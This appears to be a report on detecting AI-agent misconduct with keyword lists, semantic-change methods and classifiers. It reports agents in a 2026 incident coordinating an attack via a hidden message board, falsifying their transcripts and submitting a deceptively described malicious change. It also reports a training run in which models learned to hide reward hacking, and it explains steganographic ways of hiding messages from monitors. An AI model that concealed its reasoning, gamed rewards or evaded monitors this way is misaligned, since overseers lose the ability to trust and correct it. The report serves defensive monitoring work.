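The larger set had more than four times as many transcripts, and the two percentages measure different things, so the percentages don't establish that the path string had three times the recall of the indicators. If activity had been spread evenly among the 1,300 transcripts, any 285 of them would have held about 20% of it, so the indicators may have done slightly better than a random selection of the same size.

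A more basic problem with the comparison is that OpenAI's list of intrusion indicators already included the path string. If OpenAI had searched the same runs and kept every transcript that matched any indicator, it would have found every transcript that the string found by itself. OpenAI must have narrowed the first set in some other way, which could explain the whole difference.

The second search used one string to find nearly all the agents that used the board, and nobody had to understand their messages. An agent had to use the same path to post whether it called itself poisoned, talked about oracles or wrote nonsense. Structural markers like this are useful because they don't change with the writer's vocabulary.

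The system fixed the path in this string, but the agents had chosen "zz", probably because it put their messages at the top of the listing. The storage area contained about 20 million entries, and the 18.8 million without "zz" did not look like deliberate communication. A search for the path alone could therefore have matched agents that had used the storage area but never the board. Including "zz" made the search much more specific, but also made it depend on a habit that the agents could have dropped at any time.

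Investigators also couldn't search for the board's path until someone had discovered the board. A structural marker such as a path helps them find the rest of an activity they already know about, but it is much less useful for noticing a new one. A crude list of alarming words may work better for that. For example, an agent that found the board wrote in ordinary language, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

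The 90% figure also doesn't account for conversations elsewhere, because the investigators measured coverage using only messages from the storage area that the string named. Agents were using a different board about five hours before the main one began, and they sometimes shared files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within the software store. The investigators' own understanding was consistent with this estimate, but they had not examined it carefully.

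A search for the board's path finds agents that went to the board, but it can't distinguish those that joined the attack from those that didn't. Roughly 700 of the 1,300 transcripts showed an agent taking part, so treating every transcript in this set as an attacker's would give a precision of a little over 50%. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it.

### Mistakes by the language-model analysts

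Learning what the agents had done required reading their transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. At about three words for every four tokens and 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read one million tokens, or 65,000 hours for 1,300 transcripts of that length. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI.

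The model went through the full set of transcripts 12 times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents. In each sweep, it listed the most relevant entries with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5. More copies of the model then studied the results and wrote well over a thousand pages of reports.

Some of the errors were ordinary false positives and misses. A sweep for agents that had considered alerting humans returned ten examples, of which only three to six were real. This did little harm because people could check ten examples by hand. The misses were more serious. An early sweep for deception did not detect that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A later sweep for this falsification found 96 affected transcripts but still missed several cases the investigators knew about, including one by the board's founder.

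The answer could also depend on how the model interpreted the question. One sweep put the share of agents with a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts at about 20%, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted messages by project and separated plans to alter transcripts from plans to trick the scorer so poorly that the investigators merged the two categories.

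Analysts also made mistakes outside classification. One made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Another left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time.

One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The model's account didn't make clear that the agent had been deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of the model to review the case, it said that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change. The second copy understood the messages well enough, but it accepted the agents' idea of what counted as permission even though the board had no authority to approve anything.

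Wijk and colleagues say that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the incident, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They worry that this made their picture of the incident too charitable. They didn't catch the model lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have. They think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of its errors, though no team of people could have read so much in six days.

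The models' work was easier to trust where a program could check it. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators and their AI assistants built a method to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 tests on known times, the median error was 12 seconds. That median makes the method look more accurate than it was, because known times tend to come in clusters. Where they were sparse, the worst estimate was off by about nine hours.

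## How meanings drift and how a word list goes out of date

OpenAI could find nearly every agent that used the message board because the board's path stayed the same all week. Word use is less stable, so a keyword list can get worse even if nobody edits it. This happens when a new word appears, an existing word gains a new meaning, or a familiar word becomes more or less common. The examples below are invented.

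| Change | Example | Effect on an unchanged list |
|---|---|---|
| A new word appears | Agents coin "fauxpass" for a faked test result | Recall falls |
| An unlisted word gains a sense | "Gardening" comes to mean deleting records | Recall falls |
| A listed word gains a harmless sense | A company releases a backup tool called Bypass | Precision falls |
| A listed word becomes more common in harmless text | More agents administer servers, so "kill" occurs more often | Precision falls |

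A new sense can therefore lower precision if the word is on the list, or recall if it isn't. A change in frequency mainly lowers precision, but it lowers recall if agents switch from a listed wording to an existing unlisted one, such as from "delete" to "clear out".

Falling recall also reduces precision, because the list makes fewer correct flags while the number of false flags stays the same. In the example of a million transcripts, the list made 60 correct flags and 19,998 false flags. If new wordings cut the correct flags to 30, precision would halve, from 0.3% to 0.15%.

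Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, describe several ways words change meaning. A meaning can narrow, as when "queen" stopped referring to any wife or woman, or broaden, as when "moon" came to include the satellites of other planets. In metonymy, a word comes to stand for something closely associated with it. "Board", for example, went from meaning a table to meaning the people sitting around it. Metaphor relies on resemblance, as when "grasp" came to mean "understand". Words can also become more or less favourable; "nice", for example, once meant "foolish".

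Broadening is mostly a problem for words already on a list, because it adds harmless uses. Metaphor and metonymy can give an everyday word a sense that no analyst would think to list. o3's use of "Redwood" for testing in general looks like metonymy, and its changing use of "watchers" is closer to metaphor.

### How fast an unchanged list decays

Suppose that in each period, new wordings replace a share d of the wordings agents use for some kind of misconduct, and nobody updates the list. If recall starts at r₀, then after t periods it is

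r(t) = r₀ × (1 − d)ᵗ

With r₀ = 60% and d = 10%, recall falls like this:

| Periods without an update | Recall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 6 | 32% |
| 12 | 17% |

At this rate, recall halves about every six and a half periods.

The formula assumes that the replacement rate is constant, that listed and unlisted wordings are equally likely to fall out of use, that new wordings never match the list, and that old ones never return. It also treats the share of wordings on the list as the share of transcripts the list catches, which is wrong if some wordings are much more common than others or if agents mention their misconduct several times in different words. Listed words would disappear faster than the formula predicts if writers deliberately avoided them.

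A constant rate is especially unrealistic for agents, because a company may run one version of a model for months and then replace it overnight. Suppose wording doesn't change for six periods, and then a new version replaces 47% of it at once. Recall ends up at the same 32%, but it stays at 60% until the day of the release, so a measurement from the week before would greatly overstate recall after the release. Dubois and colleagues noticed such differences in how successive generations of models worded refusals. Retesting a list at each release therefore makes more sense than retesting it once a quarter. Agents that can read one another's messages may need more frequent checks, since the mailbox convention spread within hours in July 2026.

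Updating the list helps only as much as the updates catch. If each update adds entries that cover a share u of the newest wordings, then

r(t) = u + (r₀ − u) × (1 − d)ᵗ

so recall gradually approaches u. A list that starts at 60% and whose updates catch 40% of new wordings will have a recall of about 46% after 12 periods and will eventually settle at 40%. The effort that went into the original list makes no difference in the long run.

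Good estimates of d are hard to find, even for human language. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, ran the hate-speech models published by Davidson and colleagues on a different set of tweets. Accuracy fell from 90% to 76%, which they took as a sign that language had evolved. But the tweets dated from 2016 and 2017, and Davidson and colleagues published their work in 2017, so language had had little time to change. Different labeling alone could also explain the drop, because Ali and colleagues counted abusive posts as hate speech, while Davidson and colleagues separated hateful tweets from merely offensive ones.

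### Measuring a change in meaning

To find out whether a word has changed its meaning, researchers first collect sentences that contain it from two periods. A language model converts each use of the word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the surrounding sentence, so that uses in similar contexts get similar vectors. The researchers then compare the two sets of vectors. The most common measure is the average distance between an earlier use and a later one:

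change = average of (1 − cos(a, b)) over all pairs of an earlier use a and a later use b

Here cos(a, b) is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Alternatively, a program can group the vectors into clusters that stand for senses and count how many uses from each period fall into each cluster. Finally, people read examples to check whether the meaning changed.

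*SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020) created the standard test of these methods, a contest that 33 teams entered. It covered 156 words in English, German, Latin and Swedish, with texts from two periods for each language. The English texts came from 1810–1860 and 1960–2010. To establish the right answers for the modern languages, annotators read pairs of sentences containing the same word and rated how related its meanings were, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). A program then grouped the uses into senses. The annotation took about 1,000 hours.

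The organisers illustrate the result with "cell":

| | Chamber | Biology | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in the earlier period | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Uses in the later period | 4 | 11 | 18 |

Teams had to say whether each word had gained or lost a sense, and rank the words by how much their mix of senses had changed. The organisers measured that change with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when a word's earlier and later mixes are the same and 1 when they have no sense in common. "Cell" gained a sense, and its distance is about 0.60.

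A word's total change score doesn't reliably show whether the word has gained or lost a sense. The Swedish word "ledning" gained a sense but scored only 0.34, because the new sense was fairly rare. The German "Eintagsfliege", which means a mayfly or something short-lived, scored 0.66 without gaining or losing a sense, because the less common of its two main senses became the more common one. An investigator would usually care more about a case like "ledning", since a new sense for misconduct is likely to be rare at first. Ranking words by total change would place such a word too low on the list.

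On the first question, the best system was correct for 69% of words on average, while answering "no change" every time would have scored 58%. On the ranking, the best average correlation with the human answers was 0.53, where 1 is perfect. Many systems were biased towards reporting change in rare words and in words whose frequency had changed, even though the organisers had balanced the test words for frequency. A tool with this bias could report a new sense of "kill" when the word had only become more frequent because the company had hired out more agents to administer servers.

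The test has flaws. In the first 100 lines of the older Swedish text, Phan-Tat and colleagues found 212 words garbled in scanning. They also argue that the official answers missed a change in the meaning of the German word "Seminar", from a university department to a course. Because the test compares only two periods, it can't show whether a meaning changed gradually or suddenly.

Newer systems are better at the ranking. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.69 across seven languages, including the original four. Its method uses a model trained to tell whether two uses of a word have the same meaning, and pairs up similar uses from the two periods. Averaging over all pairs instead scored 0.64. Such specialised models also do best in the 2026 version of the testbed presented in *The LSCD Benchmark* (Schlechtweg,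 Yadav and colleagues, 2024), with a slight advantage for one trained on graded human ratings. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which specialised models outperformed a prompted ChatGPT, particularly on small changes over short periods. Current chatbots may do better.

### Finding changes nobody has suggested

All these scores are for words that researchers picked in advance, many because a dictionary recorded a change. An analyst with logs to search has no such list. Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild*, tested the harder task of finding changed words without one. They had several methods rank nearly the whole vocabulary of a collection, and people then checked each method's 15 highest-ranked words, excluding proper names.

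| Collection | Share of the top 15 words that had really changed |
|---|---|
| The contest's English texts, a century or more apart | 73% to 93% |
| A Liverpool football forum on Reddit, 2011–2013 and 2017 | 20% to 53% |

The forum is much more like a set of agent logs, because it covers a few years and includes everything people posted. Most of the false alarms there probably came from words that kept their meaning but appeared in new contexts. Rare words can also look as if their meaning has changed when it hasn't. If a word has two equally common senses and occurs once in each period, there is a 50% chance that the two uses will have different senses.

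The methods also missed changes. The researchers checked where the 15 words that earlier annotators had rated as most changed in each collection came in the full ranking. Before any statistical corrections, the best average position for these words was 351st on the forum and 3,405th in the historical texts.

### Hate-speech lists that record or follow change

*HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) presents a lexicon of English words that gained a derogatory sense but kept a harmless one. It contains 19 words, among them "snowflake", "shill" and "tart", with 117 definitions, 44 of them derogatory.

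The researchers started with 21,263 entries from nine existing lists and used dictionary data and simple rules to cut these to 2,503. Each remaining word had both offensive and neutral definitions, and occurred at least four times in American newspapers from 1770–1964 and at least four times in online posts from 2001–2024. They then gave a small language model each word's definitions, without the word itself, and kept the 522 words it classified as having both offensive and inoffensive senses. Next, two versions of Google's Gemini 3 classified the words as offensive or not, once in the role of an early 20th-century linguist and once as a modern one. A word counted as changed if the classifications from the two roles differed.

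In the last step, two runs of the same model agreed on only about 20% of the words they selected, and runs of different models agreed on about 5%. The researchers therefore ran each model ten times, pooled its answers, and kept the 23 words that both models had selected at least once. They removed four by hand.

As a check, the researchers had tracked five words they already knew had changed in meaning, and all five survived. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the instructions for the early 20th-century role named "snowflake" as a word that was not offensive, which gave the model half the answer.

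All 19 words changed from neutral to derogatory, but the researchers acknowledge that their sources made this likely. Newspapers rarely printed abuse, while most of the modern posts came from extremist forums. Requiring each word to occur in both collections also excludes new coinages. HALTT could help test whether a moderation system can distinguish neutral from derogatory uses of a word, but Franzese and colleagues did not use it to test any.

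Ali and colleagues tried to update a word list automatically. They began with 749 toxic words and calculated a vector for every word in their collection of posts. A word became a candidate for the list if its vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 to the vector of a listed word. People then reviewed the candidates and rejected 36%. The largest version of the list had 1,433 words.

This method finds words used in similar contexts, so an ambiguous starting word can add many irrelevant words to the list. One of the source lists included "India" as a slur. The researchers removed it because the program would otherwise have proposed the names of other countries.

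They used the lists to supply a set of classifiers with clues, and didn't simply flag every match. The longer list helped one classifier a good deal but had mixed effects on another:

| Classifier | Precision for hate speech, short list → long list | Recall for hate speech, short list → long list |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 74% → 86% | 74% → 93% |
| Linear support vector machine | 69% → 90% | 77% → 70% |

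Both training and testing used the tweets from 2016 and 2017, so the gains show that a longer list can help, but not that the method keeps up with changes in language. The researchers also ran a later version of their system on 76,378 posts from 2021 and 2022. It flagged 663 posts and a commercial moderation service flagged 678, and 598 of these were the same. Most of the 65 posts that only their system flagged contained newer terms such as "sigma" and "thot". One read "typical sigma behavior", which is not clearly hate speech. Their system also missed a post calling someone a halfwit, because "halfwit" wasn't on its list.

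### Comparing one body of text with another

A cheaper way to find candidates is to look for words that have become more common. If a word occurs a times among N words this month and b times among M words last month, its log-odds ratio is

L = ln[(a / (N − a)) / (b / (M − b))]

with a standard error of roughly √(1/a + 1/b). Dividing L by its standard error gives z, which shows how far the change exceeds what chance would usually produce. The invented counts below come from two months of logs with a million words each. Because one count for "fauxpass" is zero, the calculation adds 0.5 to both of its counts.

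| Word | Last month | This month | L | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gardening | 10 | 60 | 1.79 | 0.34 | 5.2 |
| pruning | 1 | 6 | 1.79 | 1.08 | 1.7 |
| fauxpass | 0 | 3 | 1.95 | 1.51 | 1.3 |
| tidy | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

"Gardening" and "pruning" both became six times as common, but only "gardening" is used often enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. "Fauxpass" has a low z-score even though it is new. An analyst could list all new words separately, but in agent logs that list would fill up with file names and identifiers. The z-score also measures only changes in frequency, so "tidy" scores zero even if every use this month refers to destroying evidence.

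Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Reading Thieves' Cant*, looked for words like "tidy" by comparing contexts instead of counts. Their program, Cantreader, searched criminal forums for ordinary words with hidden meanings, such as "popcorn" for marijuana. It gave each word one vector based on its use in a criminal forum and another based on its use on Reddit, then measured how similar the two were. It trained both vectors in a single network because vectors from separately trained networks aren't comparable. When the researchers trained a standard network twice on identical text, the average similarity between a word's two vectors was 0.49, compared with 0.98 in their joint network.

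Low similarity between a word's use on the forum and on Reddit wasn't enough to flag it, because Reddit's use might be the unusual one. On Reddit, "damage" often comes up in discussions of computer games, while people on the drug market Silk Road used it in the normal sense. Cantreader therefore also compared Reddit with Wikipedia, and reported a word only if its use was similar in those two. The similarity for "popcorn" was 0.256 between Silk Road and Reddit and 0.474 between Reddit and Wikipedia, so the program reported it.

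The program set one threshold for words with few dictionary senses and another for words with many, which tend to get higher similarity scores. It also ignored words that appeared in fewer than 20 distinct contexts, because forum users often quote and repost one another, and repeated copies of a sentence add little evidence about what a word means.

Yuan and colleagues ran Cantreader on 375,993 discussion threads from four criminal forums and found 3,462 terms, with a precision of 91% and a recall of over 77%. About 28 new drug terms appeared each month. That figure can't serve as d in the decay formula, because it counts new terms and doesn't measure how much of the conversation contained them.

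### Adapting these methods to agent logs

The biggest difficulty with agent logs is that word frequencies change when the agents' tasks change. If a chain of garden centres becomes a customer, "gardening" may become six times as common without any change in how the agents use it. Comparing this month's logs with last month's would then mostly show changes in what customers asked for.

One solution is to give the old and new versions of a model the same tasks and compare what they write. Another is for a company to assign real tasks to the two versions at random while it introduces the new one. With either method, the tasks can't explain a consistent difference in vocabulary. Random assignment is better for finding words that appear only in real work, since agents may write differently when they suspect a test. Both comparisons should leave out instructions and tool outputs, which the agent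 didn't write.

Analysts should also count the transcripts that contain a word instead of counting its uses. The standard error above assumes that each use is independent, but a single agent stuck in a loop could write "gardening" 50 times. The word would then have a high z even if no other agent had used it.

Cantreader also had an easier search than agent monitors do, because a quarter of its threads contained at least one hidden term, whereas misconduct may occur in one agent transcript in 10,000. Suppose "tidy" has 1,000 uses this month, and ten of them refer to destroying evidence. If each of those ten is at a distance of 0.6 from the nearest use last month and each of the other 990 is at 0.1, the average distance is 0.105, barely above the 0.1 it would be with no new sense. Goworek and Dubossarsky's method calculates these distances before averaging them, so an analyst looking for rare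 misconduct would do better to skip the average and read the uses that are farthest from anything in the earlier logs.

Large vocabularies create false candidates too. Yuan and colleagues chose their thresholds so that an ordinary word would have about a 5% chance of falling below them. In a vocabulary of 50,000 ordinary words, about 2,500 would fall below the thresholds, and someone would have to check them unless the comparison with a third collection removed them.

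Removing proper names, as Umarova and colleagues did, would shorten the list. This makes sense for a football forum, where the words around a player's name change whenever the player joins another club. But in the logs from July 2026, it could have removed "PHASEONE", the name of the agent that was assigning much of the work.

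## Deliberate code words and hidden messages

People give words secret meanings on purpose, as drug sellers did with "popcorn". A keyword monitor can't distinguish these code words from words that picked up a new meaning without anyone trying to hide anything, because in both cases an ordinary word appears in an ordinary-looking sentence.

### Two questions about a strange word

Does the writer want to hide something from a reader? Can that reader tell that there is a message they can't read? The examples below are invented.

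| | Intent to hide? | Can an outsider see that they are missing something? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private vocabulary | No | Sometimes | Laboratory staff call a failed run a "pancake" |
| Cipher | Yes | Yes | A letter that consists of scrambled characters |
| Jargon code | Yes | No, if the code works | "Aunt Mary is better", meaning that a shipment has arrived |
| Steganography | Yes | No, if the method works | A friendly letter with a second text in invisible ink |

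The last two rows have the same answers because a jargon code is a kind of steganography, which hides a message's existence inside innocent-looking material. In a jargon code, visible words carry secret meanings, so anyone who learns those meanings can read the message.

Speakers of thieves' cant, the slang of criminals and beggars in early modern England, had reasons to keep strangers from understanding them, but they also used it out of habit and to show that they belonged. A stranger who overheard "bousing ken", which meant an alehouse, would probably have noticed that it wasn't ordinary English. Cant of this kind resembled a cipher, which hides what a message means but not that there is a message.

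A family nickname usually isn't meant to hide anything. If a family calls its old car Gerald, "we left Gerald to die by the motorway" could alarm a stranger, but only because the stranger doesn't know the name. If the daughter later borrows the car without permission and texts her brother that she is "having lunch with Gerald", she is using the nickname as a jargon code, even though it still refers to the car.

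o3's use of "watchers" for its graders looks like private vocabulary. The word spread before OpenAI trained the model's reasoning text directly, so there is no obvious reason why the model would have been learning to get past a reader. An outsider could still mistake it for ordinary English.

Intent is hard to establish in a model, but researchers can test whether its wording depends on who it thinks is reading. Suppose a model calls deletions "gardening" in 12 of 100 runs when told that nobody will read its reasoning. If it does so in 14 of 100 runs when told that a monitor will read it, the word is probably a habit. If it does so in 70, concealment is a serious possibility. The model may not believe what it is told, and people also adapt their wording to their audience for innocent reasons. But a doctor who wants outsiders to understand uses plainer words with them, so a shift to less plain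 words for a monitor suggests concealment.

### Why the response depends on intent

If an analyst learns that agents use "gardening" to mean deleting records, adding the word to the keyword list will catch transcripts that refer to deletion only by that name, but it will also flag transcripts about actual gardening. The keyword matches the same transcripts whether the agents fell into this usage by habit or agreed on it as a code.

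The analyst's next step depends on whether the word is a habit or a deliberate code. If it is a habit, the analyst can add it to the keyword list and to a glossary for other investigators, where it will probably stay useful until a new version of the model arrives. The agents on the 2026 message board seem to have used their words out of habit, since they showed little concern about human readers.

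If the word is a code, the new entry may soon stop working. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, note that a group whose euphemism is banned can invent another. The entry will still work on old logs if the company has stored them where the agents can't rewrite them. For new logs, the analyst has to look at what the agents do and find out where they agreed on the word's meaning. Unlike a habit of wording, that agreement is itself evidence of misconduct.

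### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described a scenario that researchers still use to think about hidden messages. Two accomplices in separate cells can communicate only through letters that the warden's agents carry. The warden suspects that they want to plan an escape, but he lets them write as long as he can read everything, because he hopes to fool one of them with a forged letter. The prisoners accept because they have no other way to coordinate. They need to hide their plans in letters that look harmless and to have proof that each letter is genuine.

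Simmons found that the prisoners can hide a message in the bits that authenticate their letters. As he summarises in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, if each message has r bits of authentication, the prisoners can use l of them for a hidden message and keep r − l to guard against forgery. With 20 bits of authentication, a forger who guesses at random has about one chance in a million of success. If the prisoners use ten of those bits for the hidden message, the forger's chance rises to one in 1,024. The readable part of the letter doesn't change, so searching it for "tunnel" or "escape" would find nothing. Simmons also showed that detecting the hidden channel could be as hard as breaking the cryptography it relies on.

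### Measuring how well a message is hidden

Christian Cachin gave a general definition of success in 1998. He treated the warden's job as a choice between two explanations of a text: it came from an ordinary source, C, or from a source that hides messages, S. Each source produces every possible text x with some probability. A scheme is ε-secure if

D(C‖S) = Σ P_C(x) × log₂(P_C(x) / P_S(x)) ≤ ε

D is the relative entropy, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. When it is zero, the sources are identical and the hiding is perfect. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) defines it with the two sources swapped, which usually gives a slightly different number but is zero in the same cases.

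Suppose the only thing that varies in a prisoner's letters is the last word, "fondly" or "warmly".

| | "fondly" | "warmly" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 80% | 20% |
| Letters with a hidden message | 50% | 50% |

Then

D = 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278 bits

Under Cachin's definition, a warden who never accuses an innocent writer must miss a letter with a hidden message at least 2^(−ε) of the time. That minimum is 82% in this example, but he would miss all such letters, because innocent writers use both endings.

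The warden can do much better with many letters from the same prisoner. If the letters are independent, their relative entropies add, so 100 letters provide 27.8 bits. An innocent prisoner would write "fondly" in about 80 of them, and one who was hiding messages in about 50. If the warden accused anyone who wrote it 65 times or fewer, he would accuse fewer than one in a thousand innocent prisoners and miss fewer than one in a thousand who were hiding messages. A list of alarming words would not help him, because neither word is suspicious in itself and the evidence is entirely in how often the prisoner uses each one.

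If ordinary letters also ended in "fondly" half the time, D would be zero, and no number of letters would help an observer tell the two kinds apart. This holds for any observer that has only the text to go on, whether it is a word list, a human expert or a language model far more capable than today's. The observer will flag the same share of innocent texts as of message-bearing ones. In the earlier formula for precision, r then equals f and precision equals the base rate, which is no better than flagging texts at random.

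*Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* gives a second definition, which requires only that no program with a realistic amount of computing time can do noticeably better than guessing whether a text hides a message. Researchers have applied definitions of this kind to text from language models, so hidden messages in such text are a theoretical possibility that monitors can't rule out by reading more carefully.

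Real agents may not meet the conditions behind these results. The prisoners could agree on a method before the warden separated them, but agents in separate runs may never have had that chance. Copies of one model may share enough habits to understand each other anyway. The definition also does not cover how easily a writer can imitate ordinary text. An agent that misjudges how often people write "fondly" leaves the kind of trace that the warden found by counting.

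Cachin's warden only reads messages, but a real one can also change them, as American postal censors did in the Second World War. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The rewording should have made no difference to a grieving relative, so the question suggested that the exact word mattered.

The limit also covers only the text that carries the message, not the actions agents take to carry out a plan. If two agents secretly agree to copy a customer database, one of them still has to run a command that copies it, and the transcript will normally include that command.

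### What moderators have managed to detect

Most people who use code words online do not come close to hiding their messages perfectly. Taylor, Peignon and Chen (2017), in *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media*, studied ordinary words that extremists on Twitter used as slurs, such as "skypes" for Jewish people. They describe code words as a polysemy problem made worse because no public dictionary lists the hateful sense.

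Their program compared how words were used in two bodies of text by learning one set of word vectors from ordinary tweets and another from extremist articles and the tweets of people connected to the articles' writers. In ordinary tweets, the words whose grammatical role was most like that of "skypes" were "whatsapp", "line", "snapchat" and "imessage". In the extremist text, they included "cockroaches", "animals" and a racial term, as well as "facebook". The program marked a word as a strong candidate if at least one of its five nearest neighbours was a known hate term and the word was more common in the extremist text than in ordinary tweets. It found 55 strong candidates and 262 weaker ones, but the researchers call these suggestions and do not report what share were correct.

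They then tested whether people could recognise a hateful use without being told what the word meant. About 50 people rated texts containing ten words, two of them controls. The majority verdict on whether a word was hateful was right for nine of the ten words in texts from the extremist group, nine in ordinary tweets, and eight in tweets collected by searching for hate terms. Individuals were much less consistent. For eight of the ten words in the extremist sample, fewer than half of the raters chose the most popular rating. The researchers picked the words by hand, so the result shows that context can reveal a code word but doesn't measure how often it does.

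Recognising that a word has a secret meaning is easier than working out what it means. Zhu and colleagues treat these as separate tasks, which they call euphemism detection and euphemism identification. For detection, their program starts with plain words for a forbidden subject, such as the names of drugs. It finds sentences containing these words and blanks the words out, and a language model predicts what is missing. A sentence like "Why is it so hard to find ___?" could be about anything, so the program keeps a sentence only if a drug name is among the model's top five predictions. It then ranks words by their total probability across the remaining sentences. "Pot" should rank high because it fits where "marijuana" would.

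On collections of posts about drugs, weapons and sex, as many as 40 to 45% of the program's top 20 candidates were on published lists of euphemisms. Some of the others were real euphemisms missing from the lists. The researchers couldn't measure recall, because a listed euphemism might never appear in the posts or might appear only in its literal sense. For example, "chicken" can mean methamphetamine, but the posts might use it only to mean the bird.

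When they compared their method with earlier ones, they found that the method of Taylor and colleagues worked reasonably well on code words for drugs but failed on those for weapons and sex. They also couldn't reproduce the strong results that Yuan and colleagues had reported for Cantreader. A method that works on one community's code words may therefore need a lot of adjustment to work on agent logs.

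To identify what a code word means, a second program guesses which drug a blank stands for. It was right for only 24% of test sentences, compared with 3% for a random choice among 33 drugs. It can still be useful for a word that appears often, because the most common guess across thousands of sentences may be right. A code word that two agents use three times provides too few sentences for this. The detection step also needs some writers to use the plain words. If every agent wrote "gardening" and none wrote "delete", the program would have no sentences to start from.

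Newer language models have the same weakness. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani et al., 2026) tested whether three models could detect coded language in 2,000 social media posts, 45% of which contained it. Depending on the model and the instructions, 77 to 84% of the answers were correct, compared with 68% for classifiers based on word or character patterns. With the best instructions, which described 11 ways of disguising a meaning, GPT-5.4 caught 95% of posts that used a reversible rule, such as replacing letters with numbers, but only 71% of those that gave an existing word or sign a new meaning. This last category, the closest to a jargon code, had the lowest detection rate of the 11.

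Firoozfar and colleagues also warn that the way someone disguises a meaning doesn't reveal why they did it. The same trick can let an abuser avoid moderation or let a vulnerable person discuss self-harm without having a post removed. Their detector can therefore flag a disguised message but can't show why the writer disguised it, and an investigator needs to know both.

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested increasingly disguised versions of COVID-19 misinformation on seven language models. More disguise made the text harder to detect but also harder to understand. The study used no human readers, but the same trade-off plausibly limits people who write for strangers. It should matter much less for a jargon code, because the intended readers already know what the words mean.

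### When a penalty changes the wording

When moderators ban a word, users often invent a new one for the same thing. Developers can cause a similar problem in training if they penalise a model for what it writes about its conduct. Suppose a model can solve a task honestly, which works 30% of the time, or cheat, which always works. It earns 1 point for success and loses 0.8 if its reasoning mentions the cheating.

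| What the model does | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty makes honesty score higher than open cheating, but silent cheating scores highest. Raising the penalty wouldn't help, because silent cheating never incurs it. Training can reinforce only what the model tries, so a model that always mentioned its cheating might become honest. But if it sometimes leaves the cheating out, even by chance, training will favour those attempts, whether or not the model planned to conceal anything.

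Google looked for such an effect in an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. The training process had access to the model's written reasoning and put direct pressure on it. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

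If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

Silent hacks became about four times as common while the use of hacking terms fell by 61%, so someone who tracked only the terms would have concluded that the model was improving. The number of hacks mentioned fell by only about 10%, so the model may have discussed each hack more briefly, or in words that Google's count didn't include.

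In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change in wording. It doesn't show that the pressure caused the extra hacking, since models can learn to exploit a flawed test without such pressure.

Google found that the model stopped mentioning its shortcuts, which doesn't necessarily mean that it gave other words a secret meaning. The figures contain no evidence that it did, but they can't rule it out, because a count of unmentioned shortcuts would include any that the model mentioned in words nobody recognised. To demonstrate a code, researchers would have to find the substitute words and show that changing them affected what the model did.

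## Classifiers and language models that read the text in context

When a model cheats without using a listed word, its transcript may still show what it did. Learned classifiers and language-model monitors read words in context, so they can catch some misconduct that a word list misses and dismiss harmless matches. But they can also learn a word list's errors from their training data.

### Three steps up from a word list

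The simplest learned classifier gives every word a weight. A common version combines TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) with logistic regression. TF-IDF gives a word w in a text d the value

x(w, d) = tf(w, d) × ln(N / df(w))

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of training texts, and df is the number of those texts that contain the word. A word that occurs in every text gets a value of zero, and rare words get high values. Logistic regression learns a weight β for each word from labelled examples, then turns the weighted sum into a probability:

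P(misconduct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + Σ β(w) × x(w, d))))

Suppose a classifier trained on 1,000 log lines has learned the weights below, with β₀ = −3 and a weight of zero for every other word.

| Word | Lines containing it | ln(N / df) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| kill | 100 | 2.30 | 0.3 |
| process | 200 | 1.61 | −0.8 |
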